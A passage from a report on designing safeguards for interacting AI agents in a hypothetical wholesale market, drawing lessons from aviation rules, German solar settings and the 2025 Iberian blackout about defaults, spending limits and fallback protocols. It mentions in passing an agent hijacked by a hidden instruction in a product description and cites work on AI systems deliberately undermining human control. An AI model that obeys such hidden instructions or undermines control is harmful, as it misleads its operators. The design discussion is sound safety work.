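A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm the figure by flying an aircraft for that long. Engineers instead calculate it from the rates of more common faults. In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe requires two faults at once. One is hidden and present a thousandth of the time, and the other occurs about once in a million flight hours. Multiplying the two rates gives about one catastrophe in a billion flight hours.

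The result is credible if the faults are independent and engineers have good data on each, as they may for hardware that has been in service for years. Even then, the FAA generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a catastrophe is improbable enough. If a manufacturer cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts the set as a single failure, and it does not allow designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe. The FAA also considers it unfeasible at present to quantify the chance that crews or maintenance staff will make mistakes.

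Leveson and Thomas give an example of how wrong such a calculation can be. An aircraft battery manufacturer calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The battery fault also cut off power to the aircraft's system for clearing the smoke.

With AI agents, the assumption that errors are independent is much harder to defend. Suppose three agents check every stock report, and each misses a false report once in 100 times. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same false report once in a million times. But suppose they run on the same model, and when one misses a false report, each of the others has a 50 per cent chance of missing it too. Then all three will miss it once in 400 times. Such overlap is realistic. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, compared more than 350 language models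 and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends testing across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure.

When agents react to one another, the chance that one of them goes wrong depends on what the others are doing. A buying agent might double its orders for no good reason on one quiet day in a thousand, but do so on most days when its competitors have already doubled theirs. The failure rate of one agent tested alone is therefore little help in predicting how the market will behave.

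Some of the aviation method is still useful without the numbers. The market company can sort crises by severity and require more analysis and testing for the worse ones. The FAA similarly requires a more rigorous development process for systems too complex to test exhaustively when the possible effects are more severe. The company can also adopt the rule about single failures. If 300 of the 500 agents run on the same model, a bad update to that model counts as one failure, and the market has to survive it.

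### Limiting harm when the cause is unknown

Analysts find what they can imagine, and no method removes this weakness. Leveson and Thomas call their four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete", but people still have to think of the circumstances and causes. An analyst who never considers that confirmations could stop for everyone at once can fill in the whole table and still miss the possibility of large numbers of orders being resent. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was a type of failure that engineers had not foreseen, even in a field as old as electricity supply. A group of analysts from several operators, with one playing an attacker, will probably find more possible crises than one person working alone, and simulations may turn up sequences of events that none of them thought of.

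A partial remedy is to limit the harm whatever its cause, as a spending cap does. In *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, Kaffes advises organisations that use AI agents to work backwards from the outcomes they could not accept. Aviation rules already limit harm in this way where probabilities are unavailable. The FAA considers the frequency of brake failures impossible to determine because they can happen in such varied circumstances. Its rule therefore requires that a single failure in the brake system at most double the stopping distance. The FAA also cannot assign a probability to an evacuation, because so many different events can lead to one. Instead, it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability for evacuation aids and emergency lighting.

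To set a similar limit in the wholesale market, the company first chooses a loss that buyers could survive, such as $500,000 of unwanted orders. It then estimates how long its staff would need to notice a problem and stop it. If they need ten minutes, unwanted spending can't exceed $50,000 a minute. Normal spending is $200,000 a minute, so the limit on total spending is $250,000 a minute. If every agent doubled its orders, buyers would lose $500,000 in ten minutes with the limit and $2 million without it.

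The limit will also block real orders if genuine trade reaches $300,000 a minute on a busy day. The company could raise the limit to $300,000, but it would then have to either accept a possible loss of $1 million or get its staff to respond within five minutes.

A limit controls only the quantity it measures. A ceiling of 1,250 orders a minute holds spending to $250,000 a minute when an order costs the usual $200, but if prices tripled, the same number of orders would cost $750,000. A spending limit also doesn't help a factory that cannot get parts, and it could make matters worse by delaying the factory's order. Some harm cannot be limited once it has begun. As Reid and colleagues point out, an organisation cannot take back data that has passed to another organisation's agent.

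The designer therefore has to return to the losses listed at the start of the STPA and set a separate limit for each, or block the action altogether where the harm would be irreversible. A list of losses is easier to complete than a list of causes, because people who run a business usually know which losses would be unacceptable, even if they cannot foresee how they would happen.

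## Choosing the default action: stop, carry on or cut back in stages

Suppose the wholesale market's price service goes down, or a selling agent answers that its stock is unknown. Buying agents then have to act without information they normally rely on. Their operators need to choose a default action beforehand, because a language model that improvises during a disturbance may do something nobody has tested. If 300 agents run on the same model, they may all improvise the same way.

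### Five options and three tests

The simplest default is to stop. The agent places no more orders and cancels any that suppliers have not yet accepted. It can instead hold its position, which in a market means leaving existing orders and offers open but adding none. It can finish its current task, completing the purchase it has begun before it stops, so that a factory does not end up with bolts but no nuts. It can continue the last agreed plan, repeating its standing orders at the last confirmed quantities and prices. Or it can cut back in stages, dropping the least important orders first and keeping the most important ones going for as long as it can.

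Three questions help designers choose between stopping, carrying on and cutting back in stages. Is the action safe if the partner does nothing? The partner agent may be down, overloaded or following its own default, so an action that requires a reply may never finish. Is the action safe if it lasts for hours? A factory with a day's stock of parts can tolerate a ten-minute stop but not a two-day one. Is it safe if every agent takes it at once? Agents that share a model or a data service will often lose reliable information at the same moment. One stopped self-driving car causes little trouble, but the robotaxis that stopped across San Francisco during a power cut held up traffic.

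| Default | The partner does nothing | It lasts for hours | All 500 agents do it at once |
|--|--|--|--|
| Stop | Mostly safe, though a cancellation may not arrive | Factories run out of parts | Suppliers lose all their orders within a minute |
| Hold position | A supplier may accept an old offer much later | Prices in open offers go out of date | Nothing new is on offer, and old prices remain |
| Finish the current task | The agent may wait forever for a confirmation | Safe only if tasks are short | Suppliers stay busy briefly, then lose all their orders |
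| Continue the last agreed plan | Orders may go to a supplier that cannot fill them | The plan no longer fits the factory's needs | Demand stays steady, but so does a panic already under way |
| Staged reduction | Safe if no step requires a reply | Urgent orders continue at prices nobody has checked | Demand falls gradually if agents do not all take each step together |

None of the five defaults is safe in every situation. Power grids offer good evidence for choosing among them, because millions of connected devices with different owners follow automatic defaults, and engineers have studied the results closely.

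### The German 50.2 Hz problem

Europe's grid runs on alternating current at 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use, and falls when they supply less. It is nearly the same throughout the connected grid, so a device anywhere can detect a surplus or shortage of power by measuring the frequency at its own connection.

Under German rules from 2005 and 2006, generators on the low-voltage network, including solar systems, had to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys, notes that solar power was then a negligible part of Germany's supply. The rule made sense for a single system. Switching off a generator helps when there is too much power, it requires no cooperation from anyone else, and the household can draw power from the grid for as long as necessary. The rule passed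 the first two tests, and with so few systems it also passed the third.

By 2012 Germany had about 31 GW of solar capacity, around 70 per cent of it on the low-voltage network. Döring reports that up to about 14 GW of this capacity could have switched off at once if the grid's frequency had reached 50.2 Hz on a sunny day. Engineers had designed the European grid to survive a sudden loss of 3 GW, so a modest surplus of power could have become a shortage more than four times as large as the grid could absorb. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), gives a lower figure of about 9 GW, still three times the loss the grid was designed to survive.

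The frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 Hz twice, during the Italian blackout of 2003 and the European grid failure of 2006. Neither event led to a mass shutdown, because the rule did not yet exist in 2003 and there was still little solar power in 2006. The flaw had never caused a blackout that analysts could study, so they found it by adding up the capacity that would obey the rule and comparing the total with the reserve. Grid operators, the solar industry and government bodies began working on a solution in 2010.

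They then had to alter the existing systems. *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) counted about 315,000 systems above 10 kW that had started up since September 2005, with a combined capacity of about 9 GW. It estimated that changing them would cost €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €550 each. Most would need a visit from a technician, and the study projected that installers would manage 8,500 to 11,000 systems a month.

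New systems could follow a safer rule voluntarily from April 2011 and had to follow one from January 2012. An ordinance of July 2012 extended the requirement to existing systems, by then about 400,000 of them, with a final deadline at the end of 2014. Even at 11,000 a month, retrofitting them all would take three years. Electricity customers paid through network charges and the renewable energy levy, and owners who refused to cooperate could lose their subsidy. In August 2014 pv magazine reported that about half the systems had been upgraded. Germany's Renewable Energies Agency attributed the delays to the number of parties involved.

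The preferred replacement was a staged reduction. Under the new German standard, a solar system lowers its output by 40 per cent for every hertz above 50.2, so at 50.7 Hz it supplies 20 per cent less than before. It switches off only at 51.5 Hz, and reconnects 60 seconds after the frequency has returned to 50.05 Hz.

Many older systems could not follow such a curve, so the study proposed setting different types of inverter, the device that connects solar panels to the grid, to shut down at different grid frequencies. Each system would still switch off abruptly, but they would not all do so at once. Similarly, if an AI agent can only run or stop, its operator can at least give it a different trigger from the agents around it.

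The work on solar systems also revealed a similar flaw at low frequency. Wind farms, biomass plants and other generators with a total capacity of 27 GW would switch off if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. This default was worse because the generators would disconnect when the grid was already short of power. According to BMWi, about 21,000 facilities needed new settings, and the German cabinet adopted the change in December 2014.

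A default therefore has to pass the third test again whenever the number of agents using it grows. A stop that is harmless when five buying agents in the wholesale market use it may be dangerous when 300 do. If every operator registered its agent's default, trigger and usual order volume, the market company could check this in much the same way as the German analysts did. It would add up the orders that would disappear at each trigger and check whether suppliers could cope with the loss.

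### How load shedding works

For a shortage of power, grid operators have long had a staged default of their own, automatic underfrequency load shedding. It disconnects some customers to save the rest of the system, in these steps:

1. A power station or an import line fails, and customers use more power than the remaining generators supply. The difference comes from the energy stored in the generators' heavy rotating parts, so they slow down and the frequency falls.
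2. Other power stations automatically raise their output. If they have enough in reserve, the frequency recovers and nobody loses power.
3. If the frequency reaches a set level, relays in substations disconnect a first group of customers. Each relay measures the frequency itself and needs no instruction from a control room.
4. If the frequency keeps falling, relays with lower settings disconnect further groups.
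5. Once supply matches demand, the frequency stops falling. Grid operators bring it back to normal and reconnect the customers.

Engineers can calculate how fast all this has to happen. At the start of a shortage, the frequency falls at a rate of

f × d / (2H)

where f is the normal frequency, d is the shortage as a share of the running generators' capacity, and H is the number of seconds for which their rotating parts could supply full output from stored energy. With f at 50 Hz, a 10 per cent shortage and H at 5 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.5 Hz a second and reaches 49 Hz in two seconds. No control room could decide whom to disconnect in that time.

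*Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), a report by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, gives the levels and amounts for each step of Spain's programme that day. The first loads disconnected were the pumps that push water uphill in storage plants, because pausing them harms nobody. The percentages below compare each amount with the 25,638 MW of demand that Spain lost in the blackout (Morão, *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, 2026).

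| Frequency | Disconnected in Spain | Approximate share of demand |
|--|--|--|
| 49.5 Hz | About 2,000 MW of pumps | 8% |
| 49.3 Hz | Another 588 MW of pumps | 2% |
| 49.0 Hz | About 1,402 MW of large industrial customers, and the first groups on local networks | 5% for the industrial customers alone |

A 2017 EU regulation requires grid operators in continental Europe to disconnect customers in steps as the grid's frequency falls. They have to cut about 5 per cent of demand at 49 Hz and about 45 per cent in total by 48 Hz, in at least six steps of no more than 10 per cent each. For example, they could disconnect 5 per cent at 49 Hz and another 8 per cent at each further drop of 0.2 Hz.

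The steps are small because disconnecting too many customers is also dangerous. If a grid 10 per cent short of power sheds 40 per cent of its demand, it has far too much power, its frequency rises sharply and generators may switch off to avoid damage. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, the North American reliability standard, therefore sets an upper limit on frequency as well as a lower one. Planners must show in simulations that their programme keeps frequency within both limits for any shortage of up to 25 per cent, and repeat the assessment at least every five years.

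Load shedding became standard in North America after the blackout of 9 November 1965, which left about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario without power. Its designers were in a much better position than designers of safeguards for AI agents. They had a major failure to study, and they knew how a shortage changes the frequency and that running too slowly can damage a turbine. They could not tell which line or power station would fail next, but they didn't need to, because load shedding responds to a shortage of power whatever caused it.

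Cutting back in stages has worked in a real emergency. On 24 July 2021, Spain and Portugal lost their connection to the rest of the European grid for about an hour. *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, found that the defence plans functioned properly. Some customers lost power, but the system suffered no major damage. The incident began with poor communication between the emergency services and a grid operator, but a load-shedding relay can work without information about the cause.

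Load shedding can still fail if the shortage is too large. On 4 July 2025, part of the Czech grid became separated from the rest. According to *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, supply there was so far below demand that load shedding could not stop the frequency from falling, and that part of the grid collapsed immediately.

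The trigger is the hardest part to copy for AI agents. Every relay can measure the state of the whole grid for itself, even if all communications fail. A buying agent sees only its own orders, the replies it gets and whatever the market company publishes, which may itself be what has broken. Its default can therefore depend on how long it has been without reliable information, but not on how serious the trouble is elsewhere.

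### The Iberian blackout of 2025

The grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within about 90 seconds on 28 April 2025, less than four years after load shedding had helped to save them. About 50 million people lost power, some in Spain for as long as 16 hours. Load shedding acts on frequency, but ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls this the first blackout in Europe caused by too much voltage.

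A grid's frequency depends on the balance between the power supplied and the power used. Its voltage depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. According to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026), a power line absorbs reactive power when it carries a lot of current and produces it when it carries little. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so grid operators have to control voltage locally.

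The voltage problem began with a safeguard that worked. Twice in the half-hour before the blackout, power on the grid began to oscillate. The Spanish and French grid operators followed an agreed protocol, which included reducing exports and reconnecting power lines. This stopped the oscillations, but each line then carried less current, so the voltage rose. Earlier, when the voltage was low, staff had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power. They had to reconnect them by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in use.

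At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, or switched itself off, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. The plants behind it had been absorbing reactive power, so their loss raised the voltage elsewhere. Another 727 MW tripped near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW more in several provinces almost immediately afterward. Bialek calls this a vicious circle, in which each plant that disconnected made others more likely to disconnect.

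Those plants had the same kind of default as the German solar systems. A generator that switches off when the voltage is too high protects its own equipment, but when many do so at once, they remove the absorption that was keeping the voltage down. Some also switched off too early. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel found some generators had thresholds below the required level, and some tripped instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. The Granada transformer tripped while the transmission grid nearby was at about 418 kilovolts, below Spain's upper limit of 435.

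Carrying on as before did not help either. Spain's wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less reactive power, just as the grid needed them to absorb more. Red Eléctrica could tell them to change the ratio, but Morão notes that it did so by email and that plants had several days to comply. The direct-current link to France also stayed on its last setting. The grid operators had set it to carry constant power to calm the oscillations, so it kept exporting 1,000 MW from Spain while Spain was running out of power.

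Load shedding started when the frequency began to fall at about 12:33:19. ENTSO-E's experts concluded that it activated as designed but could not stop the blackout because the cause was overvoltage. It also had very little time to work. Morão cites a fall of more than 1.5 Hz a second, which would take the frequency through every load-shedding step between 49 and 48 Hz in less than two-thirds of a second. The whole system was down by 12:33:24.

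Disconnecting customers also appears to have pushed the voltage higher. Customers' equipment absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting it raises the voltage, as does the resulting drop in current on the lines. The panel's diagram of causes includes a further loss of reactive power absorption from both customers and generators. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), which draws on the panel's findings, lists the disconnection of customers and pumps among the events that raised the voltage in the final minute. Bialek adds in a presentation, *Iberian blackout* (2026), that load shedding led to further generator trips.

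Red Eléctrica makes the strongest claim, that load shedding spread the voltage problem to the northern half of the country. It is an interested party, since the Spanish regulator has opened proceedings against it over the blackout, but its account agrees with the independent ones on this point. How much difference the shedding made is harder to determine, because generators were tripping in the same few seconds. Albustami and Taha note that excessive voltage was widespread before the shedding began, so the shedding did not start the collapse, and Spain would very probably have had a blackout even without it.

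Engineers knew that load shedding can cause overvoltage. NERC's standard requires owners of transmission lines to switch equipment automatically to control it, where the local programme calls for this. Spain had also had warnings that its voltage control was weak. Morão lists episodes of unstable voltage on four days between January and April 2025, and a revision of the voltage control rules had been waiting for approval for four years.

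Portugal controlled the voltage better than Spain. Its grid operator sent instructions directly to solar plants larger than 1 MW, which responded in real time, and the country lost no generators in the first phase of the cascade. Its grid still collapsed because it was connected to Spain's and the frequency fell in both countries. Similarly, giving one operator's agents a well-designed default may not be enough to protect them from other operators' agents.

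The panel recommended that defence plans also respond to rapid changes in voltage. It found that load shedding can cut off generation the grid badly needs, because relays often disconnect a whole local line, which may carry rooftop solar power as well as power to customers. Similarly, in the wholesale market, some companies buy parts and sell finished components, so a default that cuts off such a company's purchases may soon cut off its customers' supply.

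### Should AI safeguards fail to disconnection?

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control from accidental ones, including those where many agents interact too fast for people to intervene. For accidental incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends preparing automatic cut-offs in advance, ranging from kill switches for individual systems to separating infrastructure across national borders. Gruetzemacher reasons that disconnection would end such an incident because it consists of "dynamics that cease when systemic coupling is broken".

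The grid cases partly support this, because they show that when harm spreads through a connection, cutting it protects those on the healthy side. When Spain's alternating-current lines to France disconnected in 2025, the disconnection kept the French grid from collapsing too, and Spain could then use French power to restart. In 2021 the separation lasted about an hour and both sides survived.

But disconnection also caused much of the harm. Each Spanish plant that tripped disconnected itself from the grid, but the disturbance continued because its loss changed the voltage for all the others. If the German solar systems had ever switched off together, each would have been safely disconnected, but the grid might have collapsed. Agents also affect one another through more than messages, as they did when the second supplier in the parts example refused new customers.

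The outcome for the cut-off side depends on whether it can manage alone. Spain and Portugal could in 2021, with the help of load shedding, but the Czech area could not in 2025. Before separating a group of agents from the rest of a market, a designer should check what the group would lack. If all the suppliers of some part are on the other side, even a neat disconnection will stop the factories that need that part.

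A short stop in trade is much less dangerous than a short loss of power generation, because supply and demand for electricity have to match every second, while most factories hold some stock and can wait an hour for an order. This is one reason stock exchanges can halt trading. Gruetzemacher is also concerned with catastrophes, where even a very damaging shutdown may be the best choice, and urges governments and companies to prepare so that shutdowns do less damage.

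For ordinary failures, the better rule is to disconnect an agent when its own behaviour is the danger and to cut back its activity when it only lacks information. An agent that has picked up a hidden instruction from a product description should stop at once, since nobody can trust even its urgent orders. So should an agent about to do something irreversible, such as sending confidential data to another company. Stopping one agent out of 500 has little effect on the market, but if 300 have to stop together because their shared model is faulty, the market company needs a plan for their urgent orders, such as letting their operators' staff place them by hand.

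### A default for the wholesale market

For a buying agent that has lost its price information, the best default is to finish the order it is placing and then cut back in stages. Suppose that 10 per cent of orders are urgent, meaning that a factory would soon stop without the goods, 60 per cent are routine, and 30 per cent only build up stock. The agent then follows these stages until it has reliable information again:

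| Stage | When it starts | Orders allowed | Orders a minute from all 500 agents |
|--|--|--|--|
| Normal trade | | All | 1,000 |
| 1 | Within 2 minutes | Urgent and routine | 700 |
| 2 | After 5 to 15 minutes | Urgent and half of routine | 400 |
| 3 | After 25 to 35 minutes | Urgent only | 100 |

Each agent picks a random moment within the given period to cut back, for the same reason that German engineers spread out the shutdown frequencies of old inverters. If 500 agents all cut back at the start of stage 2, total demand would fall by 300 orders a minute within a second. Random timing spreads this out, so that about 50 agents cut back each minute and demand falls by about 30 orders a minute each minute. Suppliers' agents then have time to adjust and are less likely to mistake the change for a failure of their own systems.

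Throughout, the agent pays no more than 10 per cent above the last confirmed price and orders no more than its usual quantities. It also keeps the same number on any order it resends, as the earlier rule requires. If a supplier does not reply, the agent counts the order against its budget, because the order may have gone through. The default passes the first test because no part of it depends on an answer.

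How long the default can last depends on prices. If every order costs the full 10 per cent extra, buyers overpay by $20 an order, or about $300,000 in the first half-hour and $2,000 a minute after that. If buyers can survive a loss of $500,000, the default is safe for a little over two hours, and then a person has to decide whether urgent buying should go on. If the agents carried on as normal under the same price limit, they could lose $500,000 in 25 minutes.

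Stopping for an hour would avoid any overpayment but leave 60,000 orders unplaced, 6,000 of them urgent. If the market can process at most 1,250 orders a minute, it has room for only 250 on top of the usual 1,000, so clearing that backlog would take four hours. Under staged reduction, the agents would place about 18,000 orders in the hour, including all the urgent ones. The other 42,000 would be delayed, but 18,000 of those only build up stock and can wait.

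An operator gains by labelling every order "urgent". To prevent overuse, the market company can limit each agent's urgent orders to 10 per cent of its normal volume, or one every five minutes. Hospitals and others with greater needs can register a higher share beforehand. The figures for each class are assumptions, but the company can measure the real ones from a few weeks of orders if operators label them honestly.

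If only one supplier's stock is unknown, a buying agent need not cut back its trade with anyone else. It pauses its routine orders to that supplier and sends only the urgent ones elsewhere. Suppose forty agents had been sending all their orders to that supplier, a total of 80 a minute. Only the eight urgent orders a minute would move to the next supplier, instead of the flood that its agent took for an attack. Selling agents need a default too. A seller faced with many unfamiliar buyers should honour the orders it has accepted and sell each new buyer a small quantity, rather than refuse them all.

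The third test needs one more precaution, based on the Iberian blackout. Load shedding was the right response to a shortage of power there, but it also raised a voltage that was already too high. Similarly, cutting orders is the right response to panic buying but would make a collapse in demand worse. If agents cut back because they saw others doing so, a brief dip in orders could lead to further rounds of cuts. An agent should therefore start cutting back in stages only when its own information fails, never because total orders have fallen. The market company should watch suppliers' sales and unfilled urgent orders as well as total volume, and be able to tell agents to go back up a stage.

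That message may not get through in an emergency, so the default has to be tolerable without it. The default also has to work if the agent's language model has failed. The operator should put the stages, the price limit and the timer in an ordinary program that sits between the model and the market and blocks any order the current stage does not allow.

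## Fallback protocols for a partner that behaves unexpectedly

A default action covers what an agent does alone. Often, though, the partner is still answering, but not as it should. Suppose a buying agent in the wholesale market has dealt with the same selling agent for months. One morning the seller's replies take twice as long as usual, quote prices per box instead of per bolt, and mention an order the buyer never placed. The buyer could stop trading, but its factory needs the bolts, and the cause may just be a software update. A fallback protocol lets the two agents keep trading in a simpler way that leaves less room for misunderstanding.

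Suppose the market's fallback is an exchange of fixed offers. Each offer lists a product code, a quantity in single items, a price, a delivery date and an expiry time. The other agent can only accept or refuse it. An ordinary program can check every field, so neither side depends on a language model's reading of free text. But buyers cannot bargain, ask for substitutes or split a delivery, so they usually get worse terms.

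Both sides must have agreed on the fallback beforehand. Reid and colleagues distinguish shared environments, where several organisations accept common rules, from open ones, where agents meet over public infrastructure without a central authority. In an open environment, two agents may have no fallback in common, in which case each has to rely on its default action.

### From noticing a deviation to returning to normal

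A fallback protocol has five stages:

1. Notice that the partner is behaving unexpectedly.
2. Check with a cheap question.
3. Announce the switch.
4. Use the simpler protocol.
5. Return to normal.

Signs of trouble include silence, a message in the wrong format, a price far outside the usual range and the same offer repeated ten times. To detect silence, the designer has to choose a timeout, after which a missing reply counts as a deviation. Suppose the timeout is 30 seconds and 99 per cent of replies arrive within it. If a single late reply triggered the fallback, a market with 1,000 orders a minute would have ten false alarms a minute. Requiring three late replies in a row would cut this to about one every 17 hours if delays were independent. But delays are often correlated, because one overloaded system can delay every reply, so the agent should query its partner about late replies before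 switching to the fallback.

The fault may also lie with the agent that noticed the unexpected behavior. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) measures the variety in an agent's recent calls to software tools to detect when its work becomes incoherent. A buyer cannot see a seller's tool calls, but the buyer's operator could run this test on the buying agent before blaming the seller.

A good question is quick and harmless, and the agent asking it already knows the answer. The buyer might ask the seller to restate their last confirmed order in single items, which tests whether the seller misunderstands the units, as the buyer suspects. Asking "are you there?" would only test the connection. The agent should ask once or twice and then decide, since 500 agents that kept asking could overload a seller that was merely slow.

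The announcement should name the fallback, its start time and the last order the sender regards as settled. Orders remain in force if both sides have confirmed them, and the rest lapse. But the partner may never receive the announcement, or its acknowledgement may get lost. If any message can be lost, no number of acknowledgements can make both sides certain that they have agreed, which computer scientists call the two generals' problem.

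A timer can limit the damage. Suppose each agent sends a short "still normal" message every 20 seconds, and may use the normal protocol only if it has received one from its partner in the past 60 seconds. If the seller's messages stop reaching the buyer but the buyer's still reach the seller, the buyer switches to fixed offers after 60 seconds and stops sending "still normal". The seller must then stop using the normal protocol at most 60 seconds later. Even if every announcement is lost, the two agents use different protocols for only about a minute, in which the buyer would normally place two orders.

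While using the simpler protocol, the agents keep all their existing security checks and spending limits. The fallback also needs a time limit, after which a person decides what to do, because its worse terms may be tolerable for an hour but become ruinous if they last a month.

Returning to the normal protocol should take stronger evidence than staying in it. Otherwise, a partner whose behavior is borderline could keep the pair switching between protocols. The agents can first run small trial exchanges in the normal protocol, with no money at stake, and return to it only after an agreed number of successes in a row.

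### When to stop relying on the partner

Suppose a normal order saves the buyer $10 if the seller does what the buyer expects, and costs it $50 if the seller does something else, such as shipping boxes instead of bolts. A fixed offer saves $2 whatever the seller does, because the buyer's program pays only for goods that match the offer.

| The buyer's choice | The seller acts as expected | The seller does something else |
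|--|--|--|
| Continue normally | +$10 | −$50 |
| Switch to fixed offers | +$2 | +$2 |

If p is the chance that the seller acts as expected, the buyer should continue only if

10p − 50(1 − p) > 2

This simplifies to 60p > 52, so p must exceed 52/60, or about 87 per cent. If a partner behaves as expected four times out of five, normal trade with it loses an average of $2 an order.

The threshold depends heavily on the cost of a mismatch. If a mismatch cost $500 instead of $50, the buyer would need to be more than 98 per cent sure. If it cost $5, about 47 per cent would be enough. So an agent can reasonably continue with a partner on small orders and switch to fixed offers on large ones.

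With the same figures, the buyer can work out what a cheap question is worth. Suppose the buyer puts p at 80 per cent, so without more information it would switch and save $2. A sound seller answers the question correctly and on time in 95 per cent of cases, and a faulty one in 10 per cent. After a correct answer, the chance that the seller is sound rises to 97 per cent, and the buyer continues. After a wrong answer or none, it falls to 18 per cent, and the buyer switches. By asking first, the buyer saves about $7 an order on average, so the question is worth about $5.

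Trial exchanges can provide the evidence for returning to normal operation. A partner that met expectations only 87 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 21 independent trials in a row, so 21 straight successes are reasonable evidence that the partner is above that threshold. At two exchanges a minute, the test takes about ten minutes.

Sometimes an agent has no basis for estimating p, perhaps because the partner is doing something nobody has seen before. The agent can then use maximin, a rule from decision theory that selects the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. The worst outcome of continuing is a loss of $50 and the worst outcome of fixed offers is a gain of $2, so maximin favours fixed offers.

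Maximin is too cautious for everyday trade. If p is 99 per cent, continuing saves $9.40 an order on average, but an agent following maximin would still choose the fallback, which saves $2. An agent that always followed maximin would never leave the fallback. Maximin is more useful to the designer, who can use it to give the fallback a good worst case, and to an agent that has lost the information behind its estimate.

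### When the fallback is safe only if both sides use it

The $2 is guaranteed only if the seller's software recognises a fixed offer. Switching to a fixed offer could itself cause a mismatch, because a seller still using the normal protocol might treat it as an opening bid and reply with a counter-offer, which the buyer's program might mistake for an acceptance.

| The buyer's choice | The seller continues normally | The seller has switched |
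|--|--|--|
| Continue normally | +$10 | −$50 |
| Switch to fixed offers | −$50 | +$2 |

Both options now have the same worst outcome, so maximin no longer favours either. If the buyer has to choose between them, it should continue whenever the probability that the seller is still using the normal protocol exceeds 52/112, or about 46 per cent. A buyer that puts this probability at 60 per cent would have switched under the earlier payoffs but should now continue, although it expects to lose $14 an order.

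The buyer would do better to pause, which costs nothing for a few minutes if the factory has stock. Continuing is better than pausing only if the buyer is more than 83 per cent sure that the seller is still in the normal protocol, and switching is better only if it is more than 96 per cent sure that the seller has switched. If neither condition is met, the buyer should place no orders with that seller. A fallback that needs both sides should therefore begin with a pause long enough for the partner's timer to run out. Better still, the designer can remove the problem by making fixed offers safe for one side to use alone, for example by giving them a format that software in normal mode rejects.

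### What pilots do when the radio fails

For decades, aviation has had a fallback for when a partner goes silent. The US version, section 91.185 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to flights under instrument flight rules, which let pilots fly through cloud while air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. Under the rule, published in eCFR's *IFR operations*, a pilot who loses two-way radio contact must continue visually and land as soon as practicable if the weather allows. Otherwise, the pilot works out the route, altitude and timing from fixed rules.

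For the route, the pilot uses the first of these that applies:

- the route in the last clearance from a controller
- if a controller was steering the aircraft by giving headings, a direct line to the point, route or airway the controller had named
- the route a controller had said to expect
- the route in the flight plan

The pilot flies at the highest of three altitudes: the last one a controller assigned, the minimum for that stretch of the route, and any a controller had said to expect. A pilot cleared for 7,000 feet climbs to 9,000 where mountains make that the minimum, then returns to 7,000. At the destination, the pilot starts the approach as close as possible to the time a controller had given for further clearance or, if the controller gave none, to the arrival time calculated from the flight plan.

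These rules work because the pilot and the controller both have the flight plan and the last clearance, so each can work out where the aircraft should go next without a message from the other. According to the FAA's *Section 4. Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, part of its manual for pilots, controllers managing traffic assume that the silent pilot is following section 91.185. They can then move other aircraft out of the way.

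The pilot also announces the failure by setting the transponder, a device that answers radar signals, to code 7600. According to the manual, the aircraft may be outside radar coverage, so the announcement may not arrive, but the route and altitude rules apply either way.

The FAA's *Chapter 10. Emergencies* advises controllers to ask a silent pilot to acknowledge by making a turn or sending an identification signal from the transponder. If the aircraft's radio can receive but not transmit, the controller and pilot can still communicate this way, though slowly.

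*Communication Failure Policy Review* (2025), from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), traces the international version of the rule to 1948. It notes that pilot and controller are unlikely to notice a failure at the same moment, and that in a large sector the controller may not find out for many minutes. It therefore calls for the pilot to keep to the last clearance for a minimum time before doing anything else. In airspace without radar, the international rule already requires pilots to hold their last assigned speed and level for 20 minutes after a missed position report, which serves the same purpose as the timer in the wholesale market.

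Pilots' associations have asked for more freedom, such as the option to return to the departure airport or divert to another. IFATCA accepts that this may help the crew, but a controller who does not know which option the pilot has chosen must keep other traffic clear of every option. Pilots could signal their choice with special transponder codes, but ordinary flights already use most of the proposed codes, and equipment does not treat them as emergency signals. Europe has adopted one, 7601, for a pilot who will stay in visual conditions and land at the nearest suitable airport. For AI agents, this is a reason to agree on very few fallbacks and reserve a distinct message for each.

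Drones need a further rule because the pilot is on the ground. If the control link fails, the remote pilot can no longer steer the drone, which has to follow a contingency path set beforehand. But the pilot may still be able to phone the controller and explain what the drone will do. IFATCA wants drones that lose radio contact to behave as crewed aircraft do, so that controllers do not have to learn two sets of expectations. Similarly, an operator that loses contact with its own buying agent cannot steer it, but can tell the market company what the agent's program will do next.

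### Where the radio rules have failed

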